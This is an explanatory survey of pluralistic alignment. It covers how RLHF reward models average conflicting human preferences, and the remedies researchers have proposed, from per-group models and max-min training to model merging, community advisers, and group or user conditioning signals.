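# Scaling pluralistic alignment from a handful of groups to millions of users

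## How assistants learn human preferences, and what averaging loses

AI alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. Pluralistic alignment is the branch of alignment research concerned with building systems that serve or represent people whose preferences and values differ. It arose from the way companies train assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers collect judgments from many people about which of two answers is better, fit one scoring function to all of those judgments, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. This works when the judges agree, but when they disagree, the single score is a compromise whose terms nobody chose openly, and some users get answers they would have rejected.

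Since about 2022, researchers have proposed remedies ranging from a separate model for each of a few groups to systems that store information about every user. Each changes some step of the same standard procedure, so this section describes that procedure first.

### From preference pairs to a trained assistant

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers usually turn it into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard form of this method to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first train the model on example conversations until it answers questions instead of continuing them. They then collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. They use these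 pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores how much people would like an answer. Finally, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm changes the assistant's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on data from about 33,000 prompts, while Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs.

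Comparisons are popular because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. But each comparison provides limited information. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other one. Some labelling screens let people rate how strongly they prefer either answer on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. The labellers are mostly paid professionals, not the assistant's eventual users. Other AI models now supply part of the preference data too, but the leading companies do not publish what share.

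To turn wins and losses into scores, developers normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward 2 higher for A gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between rewards. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable by minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

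Suppose that an assistant can answer a certain question briefly or at length, and that 60% of users prefer the short answer and 40% the long one. Write Δ for the reward of the short answer minus the reward of the long one. The average loss is

−0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln σ(−Δ)

and it is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.6, so that Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The fitted reward reproduces the split exactly. So far the procedure has lost only the identity of the people on each side. The larger loss comes when the assistant maximizes this reward. The short answer scores higher whoever is asking, so everyone gets short answers, and 40% of users get the version they like less every time.

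Developers soften the maximization with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats reward learning as a kind of voting, give the ideal solution in closed form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The parameter β sets how strongly training favors reward. (Many texts, including Lambert's, use β for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse.) In the example, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a short answer by 1.5 to the power β. If the starting model gave short and long answers equally often, β = 1 yields 60% short answers, β = 5 yields 88%, and β = 10 yields 98%. If it gave short answers only a fifth of the time, β = 1 yields 27%, even though the majority prefers them. Only certain combinations of β and starting frequencies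 reproduce the 60/40 split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) introduced the name "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model gives only one kind of answer, and proved that it can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

Taking a majority vote among labelers before fitting a model makes the problem worse, and Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this. Every label in the example then becomes "short", and the fitted gap has no finite value because widening it always lowers the loss.

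Commercial training is more complicated than optimizing a single reward based on a single question. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rating each answer by several weighted signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like it. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. It solves the same optimization problem with fewer parts, so it averages preferences in the same way.

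### What a single score leaves out

A 60/40 record has at least two explanations. Six people in ten may always want short answers while the other four never do, or everyone may have the same mild preference and choose short answers six times in ten. Bradley–Terry training fits both populations with the same gap of 0.41, and developers usually interpret the result as one shared taste plus noise. That interpretation is often harmless. When a question has a correct answer, most disagreement among labelers is probably error, and averaging removes it.

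Averaging fails when the disagreement depends on who is asking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, especially the labeler's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on all customers' pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they need to see how they could afford college.

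A preference pair also leaves out strength of feeling, so a mild leaning and an urgent need each count as one win. In the example, suppose the 60% who like short answers each gain one unit of benefit from them, while the 40% who like long answers each gain five, perhaps because they are beginners who cannot follow the short version. The long answer then does more good on average (2.0 units per user against 0.6), yet the fitted reward still favours the short one by 0.41.

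With more than two candidate answers, averaging can favour an answer that most people like less than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another candidate. Suppose the example also includes a medium-length answer. The 60% rank short first, medium second and long last, while the 40% rank medium first, long second and short last. The short answer beats each rival among 60% of people, an average of 0.6. The medium answer beats the short one among 40% and the long one among everybody, an average of 0.7. The medium answer therefore earns the highest reward, although most people prefer the short one. Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency as favouring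 breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they repeat the classic complaint that bland answers beat distinctive ones.

Averaging is still reasonable when one answer has to serve everybody, since some rule must decide the answer and there are good reasons to choose one that avoids strong objections. But unlike an election, which has to produce one winner, an assistant can answer two people differently with almost no extra work, if it has some way of telling them apart.

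*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, reports that pairwise choices from a mixed population cannot reveal the underlying types of preference, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough, but one is not. The two positions seem to differ mainly in whether the dataset links choices made by the same person. On either account, single anonymous choices are not enough, and the designs that serve individuals all start by recording who made each choice.

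### Three kinds of pluralism

Serving people who disagree can mean several things. The roadmap paper *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three of them and gives them the names the field now uses. For example, a parent might ask an assistant whether to give a ten-year-old a smartphone.

Overton pluralism means the model presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the set of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. On smartphones for children, the assistant would explain that some parents allow one with time limits, some choose a basic phone for calls, and some wait until secondary school, with the reasons for each. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. Someone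 has to decide which answers qualify, and including too many produces false balance.

Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone gives it. If the parent says that the family puts independence first and the child travels to school alone, the assistant reasons from there and may recommend the smartphone. If the parent belongs to a community that avoids screens, it recommends waiting. This approach can fail when a model responds to a label, such as a religion or a nationality, with a caricature of the people it describes. Developers must also decide which perspectives a model should decline to adopt.

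Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a named population does. If half of the parents in a country would wait, 30% would choose a basic phone and 20% a smartphone (invented figures), an assistant asked the same question a thousand times would recommend waiting in about 500 replies. Any single parent gets one recommendation, in effect drawn at random from that distribution. This makes distributional pluralism poorly suited to giving advice but useful for simulating a survey before running it. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their frequency, and it requires choosing a population, with no obvious choice for a general assistant that has users everywhere.

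Sorensen and colleagues presented early evidence that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism, as expected from the arithmetic of preference collapse. Research since then has covered the three kinds of pluralism unevenly. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed work available up to October 2026 and sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism and the population each one tested. Some papers counted more than once, giving 38 entries, of which 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton.

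### Pluralism and personalization

Personalization means fitting answers to one individual. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, classify it as steerable pluralism in which the perspective belongs to a single user. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalization from pluralism, arguing that predicting what one user likes does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population, and that matching a population does not show that any particular user gets a suitable answer.

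The 60/40 example supports both halves of their argument. A system can learn perfectly that one user likes short answers without showing that it has learned anything about the 40% who do not. An assistant that gives short answers at random 60% of the time, regardless of who is asking, matches the population exactly, but users get the length they prefer only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Giving everyone short answers would satisfy 60%. Wu and Bodhwani give a starker example with two equal groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers misrepresents both groups but still matches the combined population perfectly, at 50%.

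The disagreement over labels matters mainly because it affects how results should be read. Many studies of personalization report held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs on which a model picks the answer the person preferred. High accuracy is good evidence that a system predicts the preferences of the people in the test, but not that it covers the views of people outside it.

### Where information about people can enter

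Any remedy has to tell the system something about whom it is serving, and developers can put that information in four places. The simplest is the prompt, where they add a label, a description or some past messages without changing the model. This takes few resources and is easy to reverse, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that it is easy to mistake a changed answer for a faithful one. Developers can also train the assistant's weights on the choices of a particular group or person. Ziems and colleagues write that training for individuals needs much more data about each user than most systems have, risks fitting accidents of that user's history, and takes more computation.

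The reward model is a third place, because its scores can vary from user to user. Developers can use those scores to train the assistant or to pick the best of several drafts for the person asking. Finally, a system can produce several answers, or run several specialized models, and select or combine the results. The rule for combining them needs care, because with equal weights, splitting one viewpoint into two components doubles its influence even though no one has changed their mind. No weighting can restore a viewpoint that every component lacks.

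Five designs let an assistant respond differently to different groups or users. With per-group models, developers train a separate copy of the assistant or its reward model on each group's preference pairs. A conditioning token is a label or learned vector added to the input so that one shared model can answer differently for different people. A system with retrieved user profiles stores text about each user, such as past messages, ratings or a written summary, and adds the relevant parts to the prompt. A steerable reward model adjusts its scores according to a description or vector of the user, which the system may have to infer from a handful of choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses that inference problem. Low-rank adapters are small sets of added weights that change a large model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. In the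 most personal version, each user has a separate adapter.

Stored text, a vector and an adapter are all forms of per-user state, the data a system must keep separately for each person. A group label takes up almost no space, but a million private adapters can become a serious storage problem. A new user has no stored data yet, a problem known as cold start. Until that data accumulates, the system can use little except the average or a guess about the person's group.

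## A separate model for each group, 2022 to 2024

Opinion polls record how different groups answer the same questions, so researchers can use them to test whose views a language model reproduces. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the US pollster Pew Research Center into a dataset called OpinionQA. They measured how much probability nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to each answer option and compared the results with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

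Most of the options form a scale, so the comparison has to treat a near miss as better than a wide one. For a question with N options, the score is

alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale by which one set of answers must move to match the other. If a whole group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

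Averaged over the questions, each of the 60 groups resembled the general public more closely than any model did. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were further from the public than its models without that training, and they leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 had a similarity score of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative. It typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option. All nine models matched widowed people, Mormons and people over 65 poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that hardly any of the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT were over 65.

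*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys. The one model tested, from the AI company Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of speakers of those languages.

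Both teams also tried the simplest remedy, telling the model whose views to give. In OpinionQA this helped most models a little, but it helped all groups about equally, so the gaps between them remained. In GlobalOpinionQA it could produce stereotyped answers. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% say it is acceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model to answer as someone from Russia, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "acceptable" 0.5%.

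The models in these studies are long out of date, but the datasets are still in use, and Wu and Bodhwani include both in their review. Santurkar and colleagues warned against treating OpinionQA as a target to optimize, since a model that matches a group perfectly also reproduces its prejudices, but later researchers have used both datasets to score their proposed fixes.

### Repeating the procedure for every group

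The most direct remedy is to run the standard training procedure once per group. Developers sort the preference pairs by the group of the person who made each choice, train a separate reward model and assistant on each group's pairs, and send each user to their group's assistant. If a group's members agree with one another, none of them has to accept a compromise.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured what a minority loses when all groups share one reward model. They had GPT-4 play two kinds of user, one who wanted answers a schoolchild could follow and one who wanted answers for specialists. They then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two users' preferences and measured its held-out accuracy for each.

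| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2:1 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 6:1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 10:1 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

A coin toss would score 0.50, so a two-to-one majority was already enough to make the reward model useless to the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the gap between a group's ideal reward model and the shared one. The limit is higher when the group's preferences are more distinctive, and it rises in proportion to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the data.

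Sorting the pairs by group requires knowing which group each user belongs to. When nobody has recorded this, developers can infer it from the users' choices. They start with several reward models, assign each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrain each model on its assigned users, and repeat. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, this procedure placed all 60 simulated users correctly after four rounds. The test was easy because the users were of two sharply opposed types and the researchers had told the algorithm to look for two.

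In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black raters, and repeated each comparison on seven base models.

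The resulting models differed slightly. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher, or about five percentage points, than training on conservatives' ratings. White raters' feedback gave scores 0.046 higher than Black raters' feedback, and women's feedback gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than men's. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned all these scores by the same standard, so they show that the source of the feedback changes the model, but not whether the members of a group prefer the model trained on their own ratings.

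People within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, Ali and colleagues measured agreement between raters of the same group at 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. A model for conservatives, or for women, therefore still averages over people who disagree.

How researchers handled this disagreement mattered more than which group they chose. Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic on the same ratings prepared in five ways. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each answer, 0.158 when they used a majority vote, 0.146 when they picked one rating per answer, and 0.039 when they kept only the answers on which all raters agreed. On this evidence, keeping dissenting ratings made the models safer, although the 0.039 result is probably also due to a shortage of data, since raters disagreed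 about roughly 85% of the answers. The amount of data cannot explain all the differences, because averaging did much better than picking one rating, and both leave a single label per answer.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Some developers can run only one assistant, even if they have a reward model for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training that assistant for whichever group it currently serves worst:

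maximize, over possible assistants, the lowest average reward that any group receives

In each round, the algorithm computes every group's average reward, finds the lowest, and adjusts the assistant to raise it. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare.

In the earlier 60/40 example, the majority wants short answers. If the assistant gives a short answer with probability p, the majority gets its preferred length with probability p and the minority with probability 1 − p. The lower of these two probabilities is highest at p = 0.5, where every user gets their preferred length half the time. Always giving short answers would satisfy 60% of users, so the minority's gain lowers the average from 60% to 50%.

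In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the max-min assistant beat the untrained model in 58% of comparisons by the standards of the simulated majority group and 56% by those of the minority. For an assistant trained on a single reward model from a ten-to-one mixture of the two groups' preferences, the figures were 56% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for about two percentage points, but the minority lost out under the single reward model in all three pairs of groups.

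Rewards are hard to compare between groups. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but the group may no longer count as the worst served. Unless developers first put the groups' rewards on a common scale, the algorithm may prioritize the wrong group.

### Mixing trained models

Groups are not the only possible unit. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained one model per preference and let each user combine several. They chose three dimensions with two options each: answers for a schoolchild or for a doctoral student, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or an unfriendly tone. For each of the six options, GPT-4 supplied the comparisons, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A user who wants simple, thorough and friendly answers gets a model whose weights are an average of the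 three relevant copies:

merged weights = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the weights of the three copies, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each copy counts. Merging takes no further training, and the merged model is no larger or slower than a single copy.

Six trained models cover 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In general, n two-way preferences need 2n models for 2ⁿ combinations, so ten preferences need 20 models for 1,024 combinations, and twenty need 40 for just over a million. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic tone, they had to train only two more models to cover 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, but they had to retrain the rival method, a single model that learns every combination during training.

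The judges disagreed about which of these two methods was better. GPT-4 favored the merged models in 53% of the comparisons that had a winner, while human crowdworkers favored the jointly trained model in 56%. Both methods did better on average than describing the preferences in the prompt. Ordinary RLHF came first when GPT-4 judged general helpfulness and ignored the personal preferences.

The arithmetic also has a less welcome side. All the copies start from the same base weights θ₀, so each can be written as θ₀ plus a change Δ that training made. Because the mixing weights sum to one, the merged model is

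θ₀ + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃

Combining three preferences with equal weights gives each one a third of the strength it had in its own model. With twenty, each would have a twentieth. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of preferences, but each one gets weaker as more are combined. Jang and colleagues tested no more than three at once.

### When averaged weights miss the mixture

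Averaging weights is also different from averaging behavior, because a network multiplies many of its weights together. Suppose a toy network outputs the product of its two weights. A copy with weights 1 and 3 and a copy with weights −1 and −3 both output 3, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs 0. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) describes the same problem in language models, where flipping the signs of two sets of weights in an attention layer leaves the model's output unchanged but badly damages a merge. Merging works because the weights of real copies of one base model usually stay close enough together to avoid such an extreme case.

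The same paper proves that the condition under which merging is optimal fails for almost all models trained with the usual kind of penalty for drifting from the starting model. Even where the condition holds, a user who cares 70% about brevity and 30% about friendliness may need mixing weights other than 0.7 and 0.3, and no simple rule gives the right weights. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) concludes that nothing guarantees a merged model will behave like one trained for the intended balance, so developers have to measure how closely the two match.

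Models trained for conflicting goals are the hardest to merge. *SPO* (2024) found that an equal-weight merge of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, did poorly at both. The paper's own method beat a merge of two assistants trained for these goals in 79% of comparisons on a general helpfulness test but in only 41% on a safety test, apparently because the harmless component dominated the merge. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) found that strong models also got worse when merged with very weak ones.

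Engineers have since developed better ways to merge models. Some methods discard small weight changes and resolve sign conflicts before averaging. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) instead trains each model on a blend of all the data, skewed toward its own specialty, so that the models are compatible from the start. This is less convenient than the original approach, because training any one model also requires the data for the others.

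### Community models as advisers

Averaging weights requires access to them, which companies rarely give. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, left the main assistant untouched and surrounded it with small "community models". They trained six of these, with 7 billion parameters each, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning texts from news outlets and social media. Each community model first writes a comment on the user's question. What happens next depends on the kind of pluralism the developer wants:

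- For Overton pluralism, the main model reads all the comments and writes one answer that draws on them.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects a stated perspective and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it works out its answer probabilities once per comment, and the system averages them using each community's share of the population.

With ChatGPT as the main model, the steerable version matched the most common answer of a given US group on 56% of OpinionQA questions, compared with 53% for ChatGPT alone. The gains were larger for matching the distribution of a population's answers. On GlobalOpinionQA, the method reduced the distance between the model's answers and those of national populations by 15% on average, by 26% for the United States and by 9% for Nigeria. This difference is in line with the makeup of the training texts, which came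 mainly from the United States and other Western countries.

A developer can narrow such a gap by adding a community model without retraining anything else. An extra model trained on descriptions of Asian cultures brought answers 5.2% closer to those of people in Japan and India, and one for African cultures brought them 6.7% closer to those of people in Nigeria and Kenya. However, the main model writes the final answer, and on average only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in it. A third of the answer's sentences came from none of the comments. All six community models must also comment on every question before the main model can answer.

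### Predicting a new group from a few answers

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, looked for a way to serve a group without training anything for it. They added a small separate network to the language model and trained it to guess how a group will answer some questions from the way it answered others. Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose one of the training groups at random.
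2. Split its answered survey questions into a context set, whose answers the network may see, and a target set, whose answers it may not.
3. Have the network predict how popular each option in the target set is with the group.
4. Adjust the network to make the group's real answers more probable.

After many rounds of training on many groups, the network has learned which opinions tend to occur together. It can then predict a new group's scores from only 15 or 20 examples of that group's answers, without any change to its weights. These scores can replace a reward model, for instance when choosing among several drafts.

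On groups absent from training, the method scored 7.1% higher than the next-best alternative for US demographic groups and 8.4% higher for countries. When the language model was given the same examples in its prompt, its answers were less like the group's than when it had no information about the group. The method also predicted individuals' answers better than the alternatives did. For this test, the researchers drew 100 people from each of 15 surveys, showed the network 40% of each person's 30 answers, and had it predict the rest. All the questions were multiple-choice and in English, and the new groups answered the same surveys as the training groups. Predicting which of two long replies someone would prefer is a harder task, and Zhao and colleagues left it to later work.

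### Why separate models stalled

The comparisons in *Group Preference Optimization* also show the limits of training a separate model for each group. With 15 or 20 examples per group, reward models did worse than directly fine-tuned copies of the language model, probably because the reward models had memorized their few examples. For individuals, Zhao and colleagues ran both methods on only one of the 15 surveys, since training for about a thousand people was impractical. More data would help, but a lot of it would have to be collected. Jang and colleagues used 10,000 prompts, and at one comparison per prompt, separate models for OpinionQA's 60 groups would need 600,000 comparisons.

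A developer who replaces the base model also has to train and test every group's copy again, and each copy takes up storage. Group Preference Optimization avoids most of this work and storage, because its one small network serves every group.

A harder problem is deciding which groups get a model, since a group without one is not represented. The max-min rule protects the worst-served group only if that group is on its list. A community model needs text by or about its community, which Feng and colleagues concede may be hard to collect. They also concede that people who belong to several communities pose further challenges.

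Researchers have since found a way to simulate surveys without group models. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) prompts one unmodified language model to play many invented characters, then selects and weights the characters until their combined answers match a real population's. This costs about 80 cents per survey and was competitive with a model fine-tuned on survey data while using less than 3% of the training data. But the weights describe a whole population and don't show which character resembles the person asking a question.

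## One model told whom it is serving: labels and conditioning tokens, 2023 to 2024

Group Preference Optimization could serve every group with one small network because each group's earlier answers were part of the network's input. The same idea works for the assistant itself. Developers train one model on everybody's data and add to each input a signal, g, that identifies the group or user. The model then learns

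P(answer | prompt, g)

where a conventionally trained model learns only P(answer | prompt). If two groups prefer different answers to the same prompt, the model can predict both only by using g. Whatever the groups have in common, from grammar to arithmetic, it learns once from all the data.

Language models used such signals before anyone applied them to pluralism. CTRL, a model from 2019, learned from texts that began with a "control code", such as a web address or the name of a subreddit (a themed forum on the site Reddit). Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect with a formula. A model without a code has to guess the source f from the text so far, and its prediction is a mixture over the possible sources:

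P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, f) × P(f | text), summed over f

When the input includes f, the model no longer has to estimate P(f | text). Suppose that in the earlier 60/40 example, the 40% who want long answers are beginners, but their questions don't reveal this. A model that imitates the preferred answers will write a short answer 60% of the time, whoever is asking. If the input includes "beginner", the model can write a long answer every time.

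The simplest signal is a plain-language label, such as "Answer as a retired farmer from Brazil would," a technique called persona prompting. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that it works with almost any model, even without access to the model's weights. But nobody has trained the model to connect the label with the choices of the people it describes, so it relies on associations from its training texts. These can produce caricatures like the Russian answers in GlobalOpinionQA. A demographic label also ignores differences between the individuals who share it. For other kinds of signal, the model is trained to connect g with recorded ratings or choices.

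### Scores written into the prompt

In *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a method from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the signal is a list of scores that describe the desired answer. The researchers started from conversations that volunteers had rated for seven attributes, including quality, humor, creativity and toxicity. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9 and trained one model to predict the scores of any answer. This model then scored about 350,000 more conversations that had no ratings. Next, the researchers trained the assistant to reproduce each answer from the prompt plus a line such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Bad answers were useful too, because the assistant learned them as examples of low quality. Finally, the assistant wrote new answers with the requested quality set to 9, the first model scored them, and the assistant trained again on those answers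 with their actual scores.

A user can then change the numbers at any time without retraining. On 80 test prompts, GPT-4 gave the largest SteerLM model a total score 4% higher than ChatGPT 3.5's. For that test, Dong and colleagues fixed quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0. The result shows that the method produces good answers, but not whether a user who requests a humor score of 9 gets it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original training does not explicitly enforce the requested scores, and it presents a revised version, SteerLM 2.0, with an added training step that pulls the answers toward them. NVIDIA also released a 70-billion-parameter model whose users could set creativity, complexity and verbosity.

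Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the same idea in *Rewards-in-Context* to replace the merged models of the previous section. They scored every training answer with several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and wrote the scores into the prompt. A single model then covers every balance between the rewards, whereas reinforcement learning needs a separate training run for each. Training it took about 10% of the computing time of the reinforcement-learning version. *Conditioned Language Policy* also covers many trade-offs with one model.

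Users think in terms of priorities, though, and the model expects scores, so the system has to translate. Suppose that two rewards each range from −2 to 2 and that a user cares 70% about helpfulness and 30% about harmlessness. Mapping each weight onto the range in proportion gives a request for helpfulness 0.8 and harmlessness −0.8. This wastes quality, because an answer can often score higher on both. Yang and colleagues instead request the maximum for every reward whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of rewards, and for the others

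requested score = lowest + N × weight × (highest − lowest)

The request becomes helpfulness 2 and harmlessness −2 + 2 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.4. The model gives up only some of the lower priority, which is presumably closer to what the user meant.

### A community's name

Scores require people to describe what they want in terms of the attributes on offer. Many cannot do this, and members of online communities rarely explain their votes. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) inferred preferences from the votes themselves. They collected over a million preference pairs from 187 subreddits, counting a comment as preferred if it appeared later than another comment under the same post and still received at least twice as many upvotes. They then put the subreddit's name in front of each prompt and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization. The name consists of ordinary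 words, so adding communities does not enlarge the model's vocabulary.

GPT-4 judged which answer the community would upvote, and it chose the model trained with community names over the same model trained without them 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the topic. Training the model only to imitate the preferred comments made little difference, with or without the name, so the gain came from training on comparisons. When Kumar and colleagues gave the trained model the name of a random other community on the same topic, its answers beat those it gave under the right name only 41% to 48% of the time. This is good evidence that the model had learned something specific to each community, since a benefit from having any name in the prompt would have remained after the swap.

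Human raters preferred the model given subreddit names by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest ties. They were guessing what a community would upvote, and about four in ten were new to the community in question. The name helped less when the subreddit was already clear from the question, as the mixture formula predicts, because stating f adds almost nothing when P(f | text) is close to 1. The method still averages preferences within each subreddit, because Reddit publishes only vote totals, which don't show how individual members voted.

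### A learned vector for each user

The most individual version represents each user with a learned vector instead of words. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposed this method, called P-RLHF. A language model turns each word of its input into a list of numbers before processing it, and P-RLHF inserts the user's vector in front of those lists, as though the prompt began with a few extra words. Training adjusts the vectors and the model together, using preference pairs that record who made each choice.

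Each user's vector is the sum of a generic vector, shared by everyone, and a personal offset. The loss for one preference pair from user u has two parts:

loss = −[α ln σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) ln σ(m(0))]

m(u) = β × [ln(π(chosen | x, u)/π₀(chosen | x)) − ln(π(rejected | x, u)/π₀(rejected | x))]

Here x is the prompt, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The margin m(u) measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one when the input includes u's vector, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π₀. User 0 is the generic user, whose vector has no personal offset. Each pair trains the model twice, once as the preference of the person who made the choice and once as the preference of the generic user. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training on pooled preferences, while setting it to 1 removes any direct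 training for answering new users. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their first experiments.

User 0 receives everybody's choices, so a newcomer who gets the generic vector sees much the same responses as a conventionally trained assistant would give, with the same tilt toward the majority. In an experiment that shows the effect of both halves of the loss, Li and colleagues simulated seven users who always preferred the longer of two summaries and three who always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and for the generic user, but nothing for the other three. An empty summary is the best answer for someone who always prefers the shorter text, and Li and colleagues count it as a success, but no real person who likes short summaries would want one. A vector learned from a user's choices can therefore extend a preference far beyond the range in which the user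 expressed it.

One test of P-RLHF used PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 real people in 75 countries. Both P-RLHF and an ordinary model received each person's description of themselves. GPT-4o, playing the user, chose P-RLHF's answer in 62% to 66% of the comparisons. The test covered 76 answers for 20 people, too few to rank the method against others.

### Strangers and storage

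A user number alone cannot help a model serve someone who was not in its training data. The number points to a row in a table, and training fills that row from the user's own choices. In a system trained on 1,500 people, user 1,501 has either no row or one full of arbitrary values. A text description can help with a new user because the model has already been trained on the words in it. Even if the training data included no retired nurse who wants blunt answers about gardening, the model has learned something about each part of that description and can combine the parts, well or badly. P-RLHF therefore accepts both user numbers and descriptions. A new user who supplies a description gets the generic vector plus the text, and can get a personal vector after they have made some choices and the developer has trained on them.

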